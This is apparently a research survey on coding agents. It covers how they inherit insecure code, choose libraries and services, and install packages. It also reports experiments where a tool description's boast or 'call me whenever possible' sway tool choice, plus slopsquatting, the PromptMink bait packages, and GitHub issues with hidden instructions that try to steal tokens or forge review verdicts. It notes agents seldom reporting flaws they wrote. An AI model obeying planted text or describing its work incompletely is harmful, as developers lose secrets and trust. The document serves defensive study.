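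Sun and colleagues returned to runs in which three models had produced the flaw and asked each agent to review its code for bugs. On average, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. When the researchers instead asked why the agent had written the code that way, 76.5% of the answers cited similar code elsewhere that had the same weakness. A model's account of its own choices isn't always reliable, but the controlled comparison supports this explanation.

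The agents rarely mentioned the flaw without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 raised the possibility of it in its final message in 11.8% of the vulnerable runs and Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GLM 5.3 never did. A separate review after the code is written could catch many of these flaws. But the researchers asked for reviews only of code they knew to be vulnerable, so the results don't show how often the agents would raise a false alarm about sound code.

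If a developer accepts the flawed code, the next agent finds one more insecure example in the repository. In the web applications, agents told to follow the existing style wrote less secure code when there were five insecure neighbours instead of one. Flaws could therefore build up over many contributions, though Sun and colleagues tested only a single step.

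## How agents choose libraries and services

Existing code influences which libraries an agent uses, as well as how it writes code. If a project already has an email library, an agent adding another kind of message will usually use the same one. The shop in the email example had none, so the agent had to pick a service. What the model learned in training, the developer's wording, the pages the agent read during the session and each product's description of itself could all have influenced its choice.

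These influences are hard to separate because they often favour the same product. A popular service appears more often in training data, existing projects and search results, and its owner can afford good documentation. Most studies only record what agents pick, and few change one influence while holding the others constant.

### How often agents add a library

*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) examined 26,760 pull requests that five coding agents opened in 1,832 public projects. In 29.5% of them, the agent added at least one import, a line that makes a library available in a file. In 21.8% of all the pull requests, the agent imported an external library, one that doesn't come with the programming language. Only 345 (1.3%) added a new dependency, meaning an external library that the project didn't already list.

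So about 17 times as many pull requests imported an external library as added a dependency. In most of this work, someone had already chosen the libraries when the agent started. The new dependencies were mainly testing and development tools, such as pytest, so few of these decisions resembled choosing an email provider.

The 345 pull requests added 2,128 dependencies, an average of about six each, partly because a few created new projects. The agents specified a version for 75.0% of these dependencies. The share was 100% in TypeScript and Go but only 46.9% in C#. Specifying a version makes an installation easier to repeat, but the version can still be outdated or insecure.

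The 1.3% figure may be too low. Only 9 of 7,480 TypeScript and JavaScript pull requests added a dependency, although 38.1% imported an external library. Twist and Zhang worked from the changed lines and warn that their method can miss cases. Those nine pull requests added more than ten dependencies each, which would make sense if the method mostly recognised entirely new dependency lists. The sample also leaves out projects with 100 or fewer GitHub stars, which probably include many small new apps, where an agent has the most left to choose.

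### What Claude Code chooses when nobody names a tool

Amplifying sells benchmarks of agents' product choices to companies that make developer tools. For its first large study, *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) gave Claude Code requests that named no tool, such as "i need a database, what should i use", in four small new projects. The requests covered 20 categories of tool, with five phrasings for each. Some categories didn't suit every project, which left 270 combinations of request and project. Running each combination three times on each of three models produced 2,430 responses.

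Other instances of Claude Code read the responses and found one main pick in 2,073 of them (85.3%). In more than half of the rest, the agent had asked a question or requested permission before going ahead. Ong and Vikati (2026) repeated the test in July with a newer model, Claude Fable 5, in *What Fable Actually Chooses*.

| Category | Most common pick, February | Most common pick, July |
|---|---|---|
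| Automated builds and tests | GitHub Actions, 94% | GitHub Actions, 100% |
| Payments | Stripe, 91% | Stripe, 100% |
| Email | Resend, 63% | Resend, 52% |
| Databases | PostgreSQL, 58% | PostgreSQL, 53% |
| Caching (storing results for reuse) | Redis, 42% | Custom code, 57% |
| User login | Custom code, 48% | Custom code, 64% |
| Feature flags (switches that turn features on or off) | Custom code, 69% | Custom code, 71% |

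In February, Claude Code wrote its own solution in 252 cases, or 12% of all picks. When Ong and Vikati checked 50 of these by hand, about 80% were clearly custom builds and the rest were ambiguous. Custom code appeared in 12 of the 20 categories. Ong later described it in *How AI Coding Agents Actually Choose Your Stack* as the top pick in all 12, but it ranked first in only three by the study's counts: feature flags, login and real-time updates.

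Newer models wrote custom code more often. Custom code's share of picks rose from 11% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 21.4% with Fable 5, and for caching it rose from zero to 57%. Fable's 16 custom caches were small and kept their data in the program's own memory, and each came with a note that Redis could replace it later. Across all categories, about a third of the custom builds included the name of a product the developer could switch to.

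In the email category, Fable never picked Postmark but recommended it as an alternative in 48% of its answers. Developers who ask for options would therefore often see Postmark, but those who let the agent choose would usually get Resend.

### The switch from Prisma to Drizzle

The clearest change between model versions concerned object-relational mappers, libraries that let a program handle database records as ordinary objects. Prisma (2019) and Drizzle (2022) are object-relational mappers for JavaScript and TypeScript.

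| Model | Picked Prisma | Picked Drizzle |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 40% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 7% | 93% |

Only one of the four projects called for such a library in JavaScript, so each row is based on 14 or 15 answers. The change from 79% to zero is still too large to be chance. The requests and the project were the same for every model, and the first three models also used the same version of Claude Code, so the change must come from the models.

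Ong and Vikati attribute the switch to more recent training data. But their July report lists an August 2025 training cutoff for Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and the whole switch happened across those three models, so a later cutoff can't explain it. The mix of training text may have changed, or later training on coding tasks may have rewarded lighter libraries. Outsiders can't tell these explanations apart, and Ong and Vikati acknowledge that they can't tell whether a model picks a tool for its quality or because it appeared often in training.

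### The project and the wording

The same model picked different tools in different projects. In February, Claude Code always chose Vercel to host the two TypeScript web projects, but chose Railway 82% of the time for the Python project. For email, it chose Resend in 88% of its answers for the project built with the web framework Next.js, and most often wrote its own code for the Python project. The projects differed in purpose and size, so the programming language may not be the only reason for the different choices. Some picks were inevitable, such as FastAPI for a project already built on FastAPI.

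The harness encourages agents to use the libraries a project already has. According to Ong, Claude Code's standing instructions tell the model to "use existing libraries and utilities" and don't name any preferred framework. An empty project has no existing libraries, so the model falls back on its training. Companies that make agents can still favour certain products in other ways. OpenAI's guide to GPT-5 suggested a set of tools for web interfaces, including Next.js and Tailwind. Amplifying reports that Dots, a newer OpenAI agent, builds apps on OpenAI's own platform by default instead of using outside services.

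The wording of a neutral request mattered less. On average, 76% of the phrasings in a category led to the same top tool, which Ong takes as evidence that training outweighs wording. But even with identical wording, all three runs agreed only 73% of the time. Some of the variation between phrasings must therefore be chance, though the two percentages measure different things and can't be subtracted to show how much.

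A user's stated preference can affect a coding agent's choice more than the phrasing of the question. Tech Stackups' *LLM Position Bias* reports 2,000 Claude Code runs on 100 pairs of tools, in which the order of the two names rarely mattered. The order decided the choice only when the tools were closely matched, like Kafka and RabbitMQ, which pass messages between programs. In another 220 sessions, Tech Stackups found that Claude Code refused to endorse a bad choice of tool, but when the options were close, one sentence about what the testers wanted reversed its answer. The language of the request can also matter, as Amplifying found when it compared Claude with the Chinese models Kimi and GLM and got different choices for the same questions in English and Chinese.

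### How three agents choose

Armature's *Which tools do Claude Code, Codex and Cursor choose?* (2026) compared three agents on a larger set of tasks. Armature sells "growth services to dev tools" and describes the study as part of its work on influencing what coding agents pick, so it has a commercial interest in showing that these choices matter and that vendors can change them. It has published the full session records, so others can check its counts.

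Armature used coding agents to build 75 realistic projects in ten programming languages, then removed the services that the tested agents would have to choose. It wrote 1,163 requests as four kinds of user, ranging from a beginner who only describes a symptom to an engineer at a large company with compliance rules. Another model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, played the user and accepted the agent's first recommendation. A second instance of Gemini read the conversation and the finished code to identify the product the agent had chosen.

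Armature has published 5,292 of the 16,893 sessions (31%), the ones it considered valid and ready. The rules for a valid session affect the results. For example, the judge rejected sessions in which an agent chose OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting monitoring data, without a platform to send the data to. That choice is therefore missing from the rankings, even though a developer might be happy with it.

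| Agent | Sessions with a web search | Search habits |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 94% | Used search operators in nine out of ten queries, for example to search a single website |
| Cursor | 67% | Based its choice on the web in these sessions |
| Claude Code | About 30% | Opened three times as many pages as Codex when it did search |

Claude Code's rate rose to about 80% for newer kinds of product, such as sandboxes (isolated environments for running code), where its training gave it less information. What vendors publish online may therefore affect its choice of a sandbox more than its choice of a payment service.

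All three agents picked the same product in only 42% of the cases that Armature compared. For voice agents, Claude Code picked Twilio, Codex picked OpenAI's Realtime API and Cursor picked Vapi. Part of this disagreement is probably due to chance, since Claude Code wasn't always consistent in its picks in Amplifying's study. In an earlier comparison by Amplifying, Codex and Claude Code had the same top pick in 7 of 12 categories, and in 6 of those 7 it was custom code.

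Search habits may explain some of the differences between agents, but the study can't show this because the agents also differ in their models, harnesses and search tools. A direct test would run the same agent on the same tasks with and without web search.

### Why the two studies disagree

In Armature's study, agents chose Neon, a company that hosts PostgreSQL databases, for 66% of their database picks, according to *What AI Coding Agents Pick When You Let Them Choose Your Stack* (2026) by the software company Pinggy. In Amplifying's July test, Fable never chose Neon, though it recommended Neon as a host or an alternative in 27% of its database answers.

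Much of this gap comes from what each study counted. Agents often chose PostgreSQL without saying where to run it, and Amplifying still recorded PostgreSQL as the pick, while Armature's judge looked for a product from a particular provider. The requests also differed, since some of Armature's users asked for a fully managed service.

Having a user present also changed the results. Armature found that agents told to build something straight away without asking questions tended to write everything themselves, because they couldn't get permission to use an outside service. When a simulated user could approve the choice, agents picked the market leaders less often. For file storage, they sometimes chose Cloudflare R2 in sessions where they had previously always chosen Amazon S3.

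Amplifying ran its requests without a user to answer questions, so its rates of custom code may be higher than a developer working with the agent would see. This can't explain why the rate doubled between models, because the requests stayed the same. In Armature's study, Claude Code built its own solution in 19% of sessions, compared with about 10% for the other two agents, according to Pinggy.

### Well-known products that agents don't pick

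Agents often mentioned a product without choosing it. Pinggy reports these counts from Armature's published sessions:

| Product | Times mentioned | Times picked |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain | 194 | 4 |
| Adyen | 175 | 3 |
| Netlify | 152 | 6 |
| PayPal | 139 | 0 |

Amplifying's results were similar. In February, Claude Code named SendGrid as an alternative 55 times and picked it 7 times. A product can therefore be familiar to a model from training and still rarely be picked, which weakens the simple theory that agents pick whatever name appeared most often in their training data. A model could also have learned which product programmers choose for a given kind of project, which would lead it to favour that product over others in its training data.

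### What pages change

A page read during the session can correct what the model learned in training. In Tech Stackups' comparison of two database services, Claude found through a web search that PlanetScale's prices started at $5 a month, not $39. A developer with a small budget might have rejected the service because of the old price.

Agents can also reject a product because of what they read on its pages, as happened with Mailgun and Supabase, which both had everything the app required. According to Pinggy, agents in Armature's sessions regularly chose Postmark over Mailgun, another email service, after reading "1-day retention" in the description of Mailgun's free plan. Some agents rejected Supabase because it bundled its database with features that the task didn't need.

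The Mailgun case is the most specific published sign that text on a vendor's page can change a coding agent's choice, but it comes from sessions in which nobody varied the page. Agents that opened Mailgun's pricing page may have been working on different tasks from those that didn't, and they may have chosen Postmark partly for other reasons. The limit is presumably on how long Mailgun keeps its records of sent messages, which a shop might need when a customer reports a missing receipt. If it was a real drawback for the app, the agents were right to consider it.

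An agent's stated reason for choosing a product may not be its actual reason. A model can choose Postmark out of habit and then cite the retention limit because it sounds convincing. Khan and colleagues found that models' stated preferences among sources often didn't match their choices, and the same could be true of products.

Fable's stated reason for avoiding hosted services has the same weakness. In one session, it built its own login system and explained that "Supabase needs an account and API keys only you can create". Ong and Vikati conclude that vendors should make signing up easier. The explanation is plausible, since an agent can't finish a job that depends on a missing key. But the test never gave the agent a key, so it doesn't show how many custom builds a key would have prevented.

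### Changing only the description

Controlled experiments give much stronger evidence about the effect of a product's own description. *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests how agents choose between two tools that differ only in their descriptions.

The researchers started with requests from a standard test of tool use, where each request needed a single tool. They then added a copy of that tool with the same inputs, an edited description, and a name that differed only by a number at the end. The model could call either tool, both or neither. For each tool, they measured the share of requests in which the model called it with correct inputs and never with wrong ones.

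The order of the tools alone had a large effect. When the descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first tool in 80.2% of requests and the second in 13.6%. Faghih and colleagues therefore ran every request in both orders.

They tried several kinds of edit on ten models. The table gives the average results against the original description:

| Edit to the description | Edited tool used correctly | Original tool used correctly | Ratio |
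|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to be the best tool or asks the model to call it | 81.8% | 7.3% | 11.2 |
| Claims active maintenance | 61.8% | 30.5% | 2.0 |
| Adds a usage example | 53.2% | 31.5% | 1.7 |
| Mentions a famous company or person | 55.1% | 39.4% | 1.4 |
| Makes the description longer | 48.1% | 39.0% | 1.2 |
| Claims many users or GitHub stars | 51.8% | 43.6% | 1.2 |
| Uses a professional tone | 46.6% | 44.0% | 1.1 |
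| Combines several edits | 56.3% | 18.3% | 3.1 |

The most effective edit added one sentence saying that the tool was the most effective for its purpose and "should be called whenever possible". GPT-4.1 then used the edited tool for 78.3% of requests and the original for 10.5%. It used the edited tool 4.4 times as often as the original when the edit included the claim of effectiveness alone, and three times as often with the instruction alone.

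The effect of some edits depended on the model. Adding "Developed by Google" made GPT-4.1 use the edited tool 43% more often than the original, but had no effect on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Combining several edits made each of these two models use the edited tool more than 11 times as often as the original, but the average across all ten models was only about three times as often. The combined edits also seem to have made correct calls less common. The models used at least one of the two tools correctly in at most 74.6% of requests (56.3% + 18.3%, assuming they never used both correctly in the same request), compared with at least 81.8% when the boastful sentence was the only edit.

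Adding a usage example is the only edit in the table that clearly improves the documentation, but it had far less effect than the boast, which gave the model no information about what the tool did. The two tools were otherwise identical, so the model had little else to base its choice on. Real products differ in price and features, and an agent may already know one of them.

Later studies also found that models choose unevenly among tools that do the same job. *ToolTweak* (2025) repeatedly revised a tool's name and description with an automatic method, which raised its share of selections from about 20% to as much as 81%. Edits developed on one model often worked on others. Paraphrasing all the descriptions before the model saw them, or filtering out unnatural text, reduced the effect.

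In *BiasBusters* (2025), most models either strongly favoured particular services whatever their position or mainly favoured tools in certain positions. Rewording the standing instructions changed which tools a model favoured but did not remove the bias.

*Advertising to Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which a model chose among five equivalent MCP servers, and the quality of their descriptions affected its choice. It also cites a survey that found at least one quality problem in 97.1% of 856 tool descriptions. If most descriptions are flawed, a vendor could gain an advantage just by writing a clear one.

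These experiments tested how models choose from a short list of tools in their context. A coding agent with several MCP servers makes the same kind of choice. Choosing a library is different, because the agent usually starts with names it remembers or finds in search results, and a package's description can't affect the choice if the agent never sees it. The size of the effect may also have changed, since GPT-4.1 and the other models that Faghih and colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier.

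### Whether better documentation wins more picks

There is much stronger evidence that documentation helps agents use a library correctly than that it makes them choose that library. No published experiment appears to have tested whether improving one product's documentation makes coding agents pick that product over a rival more often.

Ong argues that better documentation improves agents' work, which leads to more recommendations. Stripe fits this account, since it has extensive documentation for AI systems and received 91% of the payment picks. But it was already a very common choice before coding agents existed, and Ong lists its strong presence in training data as another possible reason. Ong also describes a loop in which agents' picks lead to more public code that uses the same tools, and training on that code makes the next models pick them too. Amplifying hasn't measured the whole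 loop, and Claude stopped picking Prisma, which shows that a new model can drop an established favourite.

Agents can use a product well even if they would never have suggested it. In *Perhaps not Boring Technology after all* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison describes giving coding agents command-line tools too new to be in their training data. He told the agents to run each tool's `--help` command, which prints its instructions, and got excellent results. He also found that in existing projects with private or very new libraries, agents learned from the examples in the code and then tested their own work.

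This is one expert's experience, and Willison had made the tools and could tell the agents exactly what to read. Still, it is evidence against the fear that developers must choose old, popular software because agents can't handle anything else. Willison treats what agents recommend as a separate question and cites Amplifying's study on it. What an agent learned in training may therefore limit which products it suggests more than which ones it can use. A developer can overcome that limit by naming the product in the request or in AGENTS.md.

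Even excellent help text from a vendor is of little use until something leads the agent to open it. Some vendors now publish skills, which are packages of instructions that a developer can install in an agent. Willison lists examples from Supabase, Vercel and Prisma. A skill gives the model the vendor's own advice, but the developer has usually chosen the product before installing its skill.

### Testing one influence at a time

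To test what causes agents to choose one service over another, researchers could give them the same task many times and randomly vary one influence. For the email example, they could create two working email services with equal features and prices, and put their documentation on a simulated web.

| Influence | What the researchers would change |
|---|---|
| Trained-in knowledge | Give one service a famous name in half of the runs and an invented name in the others |
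| Existing code | Add an old file that already uses one of the services |
| User's wording | Add a sentence that states a preference, such as low cost |
| Pages read | Show or remove one fact, such as a one-day retention limit |
| Documentation quality | Remove the examples and error explanations from one service's pages |
| Self-description | Add a claim that the service is the best choice |

The researchers should give each service the better documentation in half of the runs, so that any preference the agent has for a service's name or design cancels out. They should also give the agent working keys for both services in some runs and for neither in others, to show how often it writes custom code only because it can't sign up.

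The analysis should include every run, even those where the agent never opened the changed page. Agents that open a page may already be leaning towards that product, so comparing only those runs would repeat the problem in the Mailgun evidence. Comparing all the runs measures what a vendor would gain in practice from rewriting the page. A separate set of runs that puts the page directly into the context would measure its effect once an agent has read it.

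Such a test would need about 385 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in a service's share from 40% to 50%. The Prisma result is based on 15 answers per model, which is enough to detect only very large changes.

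## Installing packages that the text names

After a coding agent chooses an email service for the shop, it has to install the service's package. A wrong name in the install command can put a stranger's code on the developer's machine, even if whoever wrote the text meant no harm.

### From a name to running code

If a vendor's documentation contains the line `npm install vendor-mail` and the agent runs it, npm requests the package `vendor-mail` from the registry. The registry returns whatever the current owner of that name has published, normally the newest version, and npm also downloads all of its dependencies. The code runs when the app loads it, or during installation if the developer allows install scripts.

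An install command in a vendor's documentation identifies the package by name but not by owner, so npm can't check that it is the package the vendor meant. Most public registries give a new name to the first person who claims it.

An unowned name is a package or domain name that a text refers to but nobody has registered. While `vendor-mail` is unowned, the command to install it produces an error and does no harm. If a stranger registers it, the same command installs the stranger's code, even though the documentation is honest. Domains carry a similar risk, because some installation guides include a command that downloads a script from a web address and runs it immediately. If the vendor lets the domain expire, its next owner controls what the script does.

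The reasons a name has no owner are mostly mundane. Heaton (2026), in *Your supplier's docs now tell your AI what to install*, lists projects that were renamed or shut down, typos, lines pasted from the wrong place, and plausible names that an AI system invented in documentation. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* also lists packages that don't exist yet. For example, a writer might describe `vendor-mail` before its release, and the team might then publish it under another name.

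### A test with harmless packages

In research made public in August 2026, Alon Hertz and colleagues at Pandex, an Israeli security startup, looked for unowned package and domain names in the files that companies publish for AI systems. According to Schneier (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, they scanned 6,214 live domains of defence contractors, big technology companies and the Fortune 500. They found 8,265 files named llms.txt or llms-full.txt, a longer version with more of the documentation. Of these, 120 pointed to at least one unowned package or domain. Heaton reports that the 120 files contained 227 install commands.

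That is 120 of the 8,265 files, or about 1.5%. The share of sites is higher, because many sites had both kinds of file and each of the 120 files was on a different site. If no site had more than two files, at least 4,133 sites had at least one, and between 1.9% and 2.9% of those sites pointed to a name that no one owned.

Tom's Hardware gives slightly different counts of 8,565 files and 237 references to packages that were missing, mistyped, moved or out of date. With that total, the share of files is about 1.4%. The packages belonged to six registries, including npm and PyPI, the main public registry for Python. The domains, which anyone could claim, included expired registrations and abandoned addresses on hosting services such as Vercel and Netlify.

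The researchers then registered a few of the names and published packages that did nothing except contact their server. Within an hour, they received a response from a Fortune 500 company. Tom's Hardware reports that the first response came after four minutes. A few dozen more followed, some from other Fortune 500 companies and some from startups.

Each package also recorded its parent processes, the chain of programs that had started the installation. If an agent opens a shell and the shell starts npm, all three appear in the chain. The agents in these chains included Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes.

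This is better evidence than a download count, because automatic systems also install packages. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* describes a package that one of Anthropic's models uploaded to PyPI. Fifteen systems retrieved it, including a security firm's malware scanner, which routinely installs new packages. Schneier writes only that coding agents "were involved" in Hertz's installations, so scanners or people may account for some of the responses.

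### What the responses leave open

Hertz's test shows that agents can install packages from unowned names inside large companies, but not how often they do it. Nobody knows how many agents read the 120 files and installed nothing, or noticed the problem and found the right package. A few dozen installations would be much more alarming if a hundred agents had read the files than if a hundred thousand had.

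The process chain shows which program ran the command, but not which text supplied the name. An agent could have read the same wrong name on the vendor's ordinary documentation pages or learned it from an old copy in its training data. The researchers could have identified the source by putting a different unowned name in each text and checking which ones agents installed, but they were working with files that other companies had written.

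The 1.5% also shouldn't be applied to the whole web. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) examined 584,107 llms.txt files and found that a plugin had generated two thirds of them. Hertz's sample consisted of large and technical organisations, whose files are more likely to contain install commands than those of ordinary websites, many of which have no software to install.

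The responses don't show how much damage a hostile package could have done, either. On the podcast AI Security Ops, Derek Banks, a security consultant, objected to Hertz's statement that today's safeguards don't cover the problem. Banks runs coding agents in a container, an isolated environment with access only to the data the job requires. A test package inside a container can still contact an outside server if the container has internet access, so some of the responses may have come from containers with little for an attacker to steal.

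Banks also called the attack indirect prompt injection. Hertz disagrees, because the vendor wrote the instruction in good faith and the danger came later. The distinction matters because a filter for hostile text would find only a normal install command.

### Whether a person would have noticed

Heaton argues that these mistakes were harmless while people were the only readers. A developer who tries to install a missing package gets an error and looks for the real one, but an agent runs the command and installs whatever package has that name.

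This comparison is slightly unfair to agents. Before anyone registers the name, an agent gets the same error as a person and can also look for the right package. After a stranger registers it, neither gets an error, and a developer who copies the line from the vendor's website will install the stranger's package too.

Still, agents probably do make the problem worse. Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Package Security Problems for AI Agents* that an agent resolves package names without a person seeing them and noticing a problem. One of Nesbitt's examples is a package whose name differs by one character from a popular package's name. In another, a malicious tool called `report` receives requests meant for the genuine `report_finance`. A model can also notice a misspelling, but a name such as `vendor-mail` is spelled correctly.

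Agents may also leave documentation mistakes in place for longer. Agents that followed stale instruction files to an outdated path usually found the right path without telling the user. If they treat missing packages the same way, an agent that gets an error from `npm install vendor-mail` will find the correct package and finish the job. The vendor will never hear that its documentation is wrong, and the missing package's name will stay available for someone to claim.

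### A name that someone had already claimed

In one case, the researchers found that someone else had already registered a name from a file published by Clerk, which provides user login for apps. In a passage quoted in the comments on Schneier's post, the researchers wrote that the install command looked genuine because it came from Clerk's own file for AI systems.

The package appears to have been `clerk-next-fix-auth-protection`. OSV's *MAL-2026-11069* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities and malicious packages, describes two versions of it on npm. They contained only scripts that ran before and after installation and sent the user's name, the computer's name, the current folder and the time to an anonymous web address.

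Tom's Hardware calls the package real malware, and OSV also classifies it as malicious. But it collected far less than a typical attack would, and OSV describes it as a reconnaissance probe meant to find out who would install it. The OSV entry does not identify the publisher, who could have been an attacker preparing something worse or another researcher running a test much like Hertz's.

npm 12 blocks install scripts by default. With that setting, the package would have done nothing, because its main file was missing and the app had nothing to load later.

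### Names that the model invents

The wrong name can also come from the model. In a package hallucination, a model names a software package that does not exist. Attackers can exploit this if a model repeatedly makes the same mistake. They ask it many programming questions, check which packages in its answers are missing from the registry, and publish malicious code under a name that keeps coming up. The next user who asks a similar question may get the same name, which now installs the attacker's code. In April 2025, Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the term "slopsquatting" for this attack.

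Bar Lanyado, a security researcher, showed in 2024 that a package name invented by a model could attract downloads. Willison describes how Lanyado, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, asked several models 2,500 questions about five programming languages and platforms and recorded which invented names they repeated. One was `huggingface-cli`, a plausible guess at the package for a real tool that installs under a different name. Lanyado published a harmless package under the invented name on PyPI in January, and it had 30,000 downloads in three months.

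That is about 330 downloads a day, but the count doesn't show how many came from people following a model's advice. Registry scanners and automated builds also download packages, and Lanyado's package, unlike Hertz's, didn't trace its installations to particular programs.

A larger study, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, measured how often models invent packages. According to Aviatrix, a network security company, 19.7% of the packages recommended in about 576,000 code samples from 16 models did not exist. The models invented more than 205,000 different names.

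The 19.7% is not a good estimate for the coding agents of late 2026. The study tested much older models and counted names in code samples, not installations by agents. When an agent that can run commands tries to install a package that doesn't exist, npm or PyPI will report that it is missing, and the agent can then search for the right one. A model could therefore invent many names and still rarely cause harm.

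That safeguard stops working once someone registers the package name, because the installation then succeeds and a registry lookup finds the package. After that, a lookup is useful only if it shows who published the package and when.

Even a low error rate can be useful to an attacker. If agents carried out ten million tasks a day and named the same nonexistent package in one task out of a million, whoever registered that name could get ten installations a day. A useful measurement of current agents would count how often they try to install nonexistent packages and how often different sessions produce the same name, because an attacker gains little by registering a name that agents don't repeat.

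Invented package names are better documented in experiments than in real attacks. In May 2026, CSO Online (2026) described such attacks as still "on the horizon", although bait packages with persuasive descriptions had already appeared on registries.

A hallucination can also end up in official documentation. Banks suspects that many companies have a model write their llms.txt file and never check that everything in it exists. If so, another company's agent can read a name that the model invented on the vendor's own website. Heaton notes that the usual advice to treat a model's output as an unverified draft doesn't help here, because the agent didn't invent the name and has an official source for it.

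### Packages designed to attract agents

An agent can also install a malicious package without getting any name wrong. In the PromptMink campaign, attackers published packages for cryptocurrency projects that worked as described but also brought in code that stole secrets. Pezo (2026), in *Claude adds malware to crypto agent*, describes the campaign for the security company ReversingLabs and attributes it to Famous Chollima, a group linked to North Korea.

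The attackers used two layers of packages. The bait packages had working cryptocurrency functions and no malicious code of their own. Each depended on many other packages. Most of these were genuine and very popular, but a few contained the malware. When npm removed a malicious package, the attackers published the same code under a new name and updated the bait to use it, so the bait kept its reputation.

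| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | The attackers publish the malware as `@hash-validator/v2` and soon afterwards a bait package, `@solana-launchpad/sdk`, which starts to depend on it in version 1.0.2 |
| 7 October 2025 | npm removes the malware, and the attackers publish the same code as `@validate-sdk/v2` on the same day |
| 20 November 2025 | The security company JFrog reports on part of the campaign, and the attackers replace the malicious dependency in another bait package |
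| January 2026 | A bot on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, describes using `@solana-launchpad/sdk` |
| 28 February 2026 | A commit (a saved set of code changes) that Claude Opus co-authored adds the same package to a crypto trading agent |
| March 2026 | New versions of the malware can copy entire projects |

The early malware searched for `.env` and `.json` files. Developers often keep environment variables in `.env` files, so this code could have taken the shop's secret API key in the email example, even though the developer had followed the official advice on storing it. Later versions also gave the attackers remote access to some machines. Over seven months, ReversingLabs found more than 300 versions of 60 packages.

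Pezo suspects that the attackers were really targeting coding agents. Each package's README contained boasts about how well the package worked, which could appeal to an agent looking for an exact match for its task. Attackers can also test a README on a commercial agent beforehand, which they can't do with a particular developer. They can give the agent a typical task, see which package it picks, and rewrite the README until it picks theirs. Experiments with edited tool descriptions suggest that this could work, though Pezo does not report any record of the attackers doing it.

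Two cases are direct evidence that agents installed the packages. The Moltbook bot, Zora, had created a cryptocurrency and wrote that `@solana-launchpad/sdk` had a function it needed. The trading agent, `openpaw-graveyard`, seems to have been an entry in a programming competition, and its commit history lists Claude Opus as a co-author of the change that added the package. The co-author credit shows that Claude worked on the change, but not whether Claude found the package or the developer suggested it.

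Pezo also states that the group's packages have tricked coding agents more successfully than people. Two cases can't support that comparison without a count of the people who installed the same packages. The attackers also targeted people. In *Mapping The Contagious Trader Delivery Network*, Rizzo found over 50 malicious packages in more than 100 GitHub repositories aimed at cryptocurrency developers. PromptMink was one of three malware families in that campaign, which also used social media promotion.

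The `openpaw-graveyard` case also shows that inspecting only the package an agent adds is not enough. The commit added the bait package, and npm downloaded the malware as one of the bait's dependencies. A reviewer who read the bait's code would have found working cryptocurrency functions and a long list of mostly familiar packages.

### Comparing the three routes

| | Unowned name in documentation | Package hallucination | Bait package |
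|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the error | The vendor, by publishing a wrong name or letting one lapse | The model, by inventing a name | Whoever chose the package, after an attacker designed it to be chosen |
| What a careful reader could have noticed | An error before anyone claims the name; afterwards, a new package from an unknown publisher | The same signs, and no mention of the name in the vendor's documentation | An unknown publisher and a few obscure dependencies among famous ones |
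| Which check would catch it | Compare the package's publisher with the vendor's official account | Find the name in the vendor's documentation, then compare the publisher | Scan the package and all its dependencies for malware |

Checking that a package exists protects against none of these problems once an attacker has published it. Looking the name up in the vendor's documentation catches most hallucinated names, but in Hertz's cases the mistake came from the documentation. Checking that the package's publisher is the vendor catches both kinds of error, provided the vendor states somewhere which registry account is its own. This check would not have helped against PromptMink, because the packages really were the attackers' own.

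Refusing very new packages would have blocked Hertz's test packages, but `@solana-launchpad/sdk` was about five months old when the commit added it to the trading agent. By then, ReversingLabs had been detecting malicious versions of `@validate-sdk/v2` since October. The company offers a database of such findings that coding agents can query, so it has an interest in recommending these lookups. Still, checking every dependency against the database could have exposed the malware before the trading agent ran it.

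## Instructions planted in what agents read

The PromptMink attackers advertised their packages to coding agents. An attacker can instead plant instructions in a bug report or on a web page for any agent that reads it. Such instructions are rare, and most of the text that people hide for agents to read is not hostile.

### How common planted text is on GitHub

*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) is the first large count of planted instructions on GitHub. Many projects there run agents that sort new issues (bug reports and requests), review pull requests or write fixes. Anyone with an account can file an issue, and the agent that reads it often has an access token that lets it change the project.

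The researchers examined 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments. These included all public issues and pull requests that users created from June to September 2026, about 95 million in total. The rest came from an incomplete archive that goes back to August 2025.

Searching for suspicious phrases did not work because 116 of the 123 candidates in a one-month trial were false alarms, many of them from people discussing prompt injection. Nakibly and Babo looked instead for text that GitHub doesn't display to human readers but that an agent receives. They found that 4.9 million items contained such text, most of it harmless notes and software markers. Two language models narrowed these to 13,141 items, and 60% of those contained only text from the project's own forms, which GitHub copies into every new item. They checked the remaining 5,251 by hand and kept 2,281, or 16 per million items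 searched.

| Purpose of the hidden text | Findings | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate a project's own agents | 1,519 | 67% | A note that one agent has claimed a task, so that others skip it |
| Steer what an agent writes | 374 | 16% | A request that the AI reviewer write in Japanese |
| Restrict or expose agents | 345 | 15% | A rule that agents must leave one section to the human contributor |
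| Attack someone else's agent | 43 | 2% | A request to send the project's access token to a stranger |

Project insiders wrote 94% of the coordination notes, while most attacks came from outsiders. There was about one attack in every 3.3 million items. Of the 43 attacks, 19 were attempts to steal secrets such as access tokens, 16 to make the agent do a side job for the attacker, and 8 to forge its verdict, for example by having it approve a report it should have screened.

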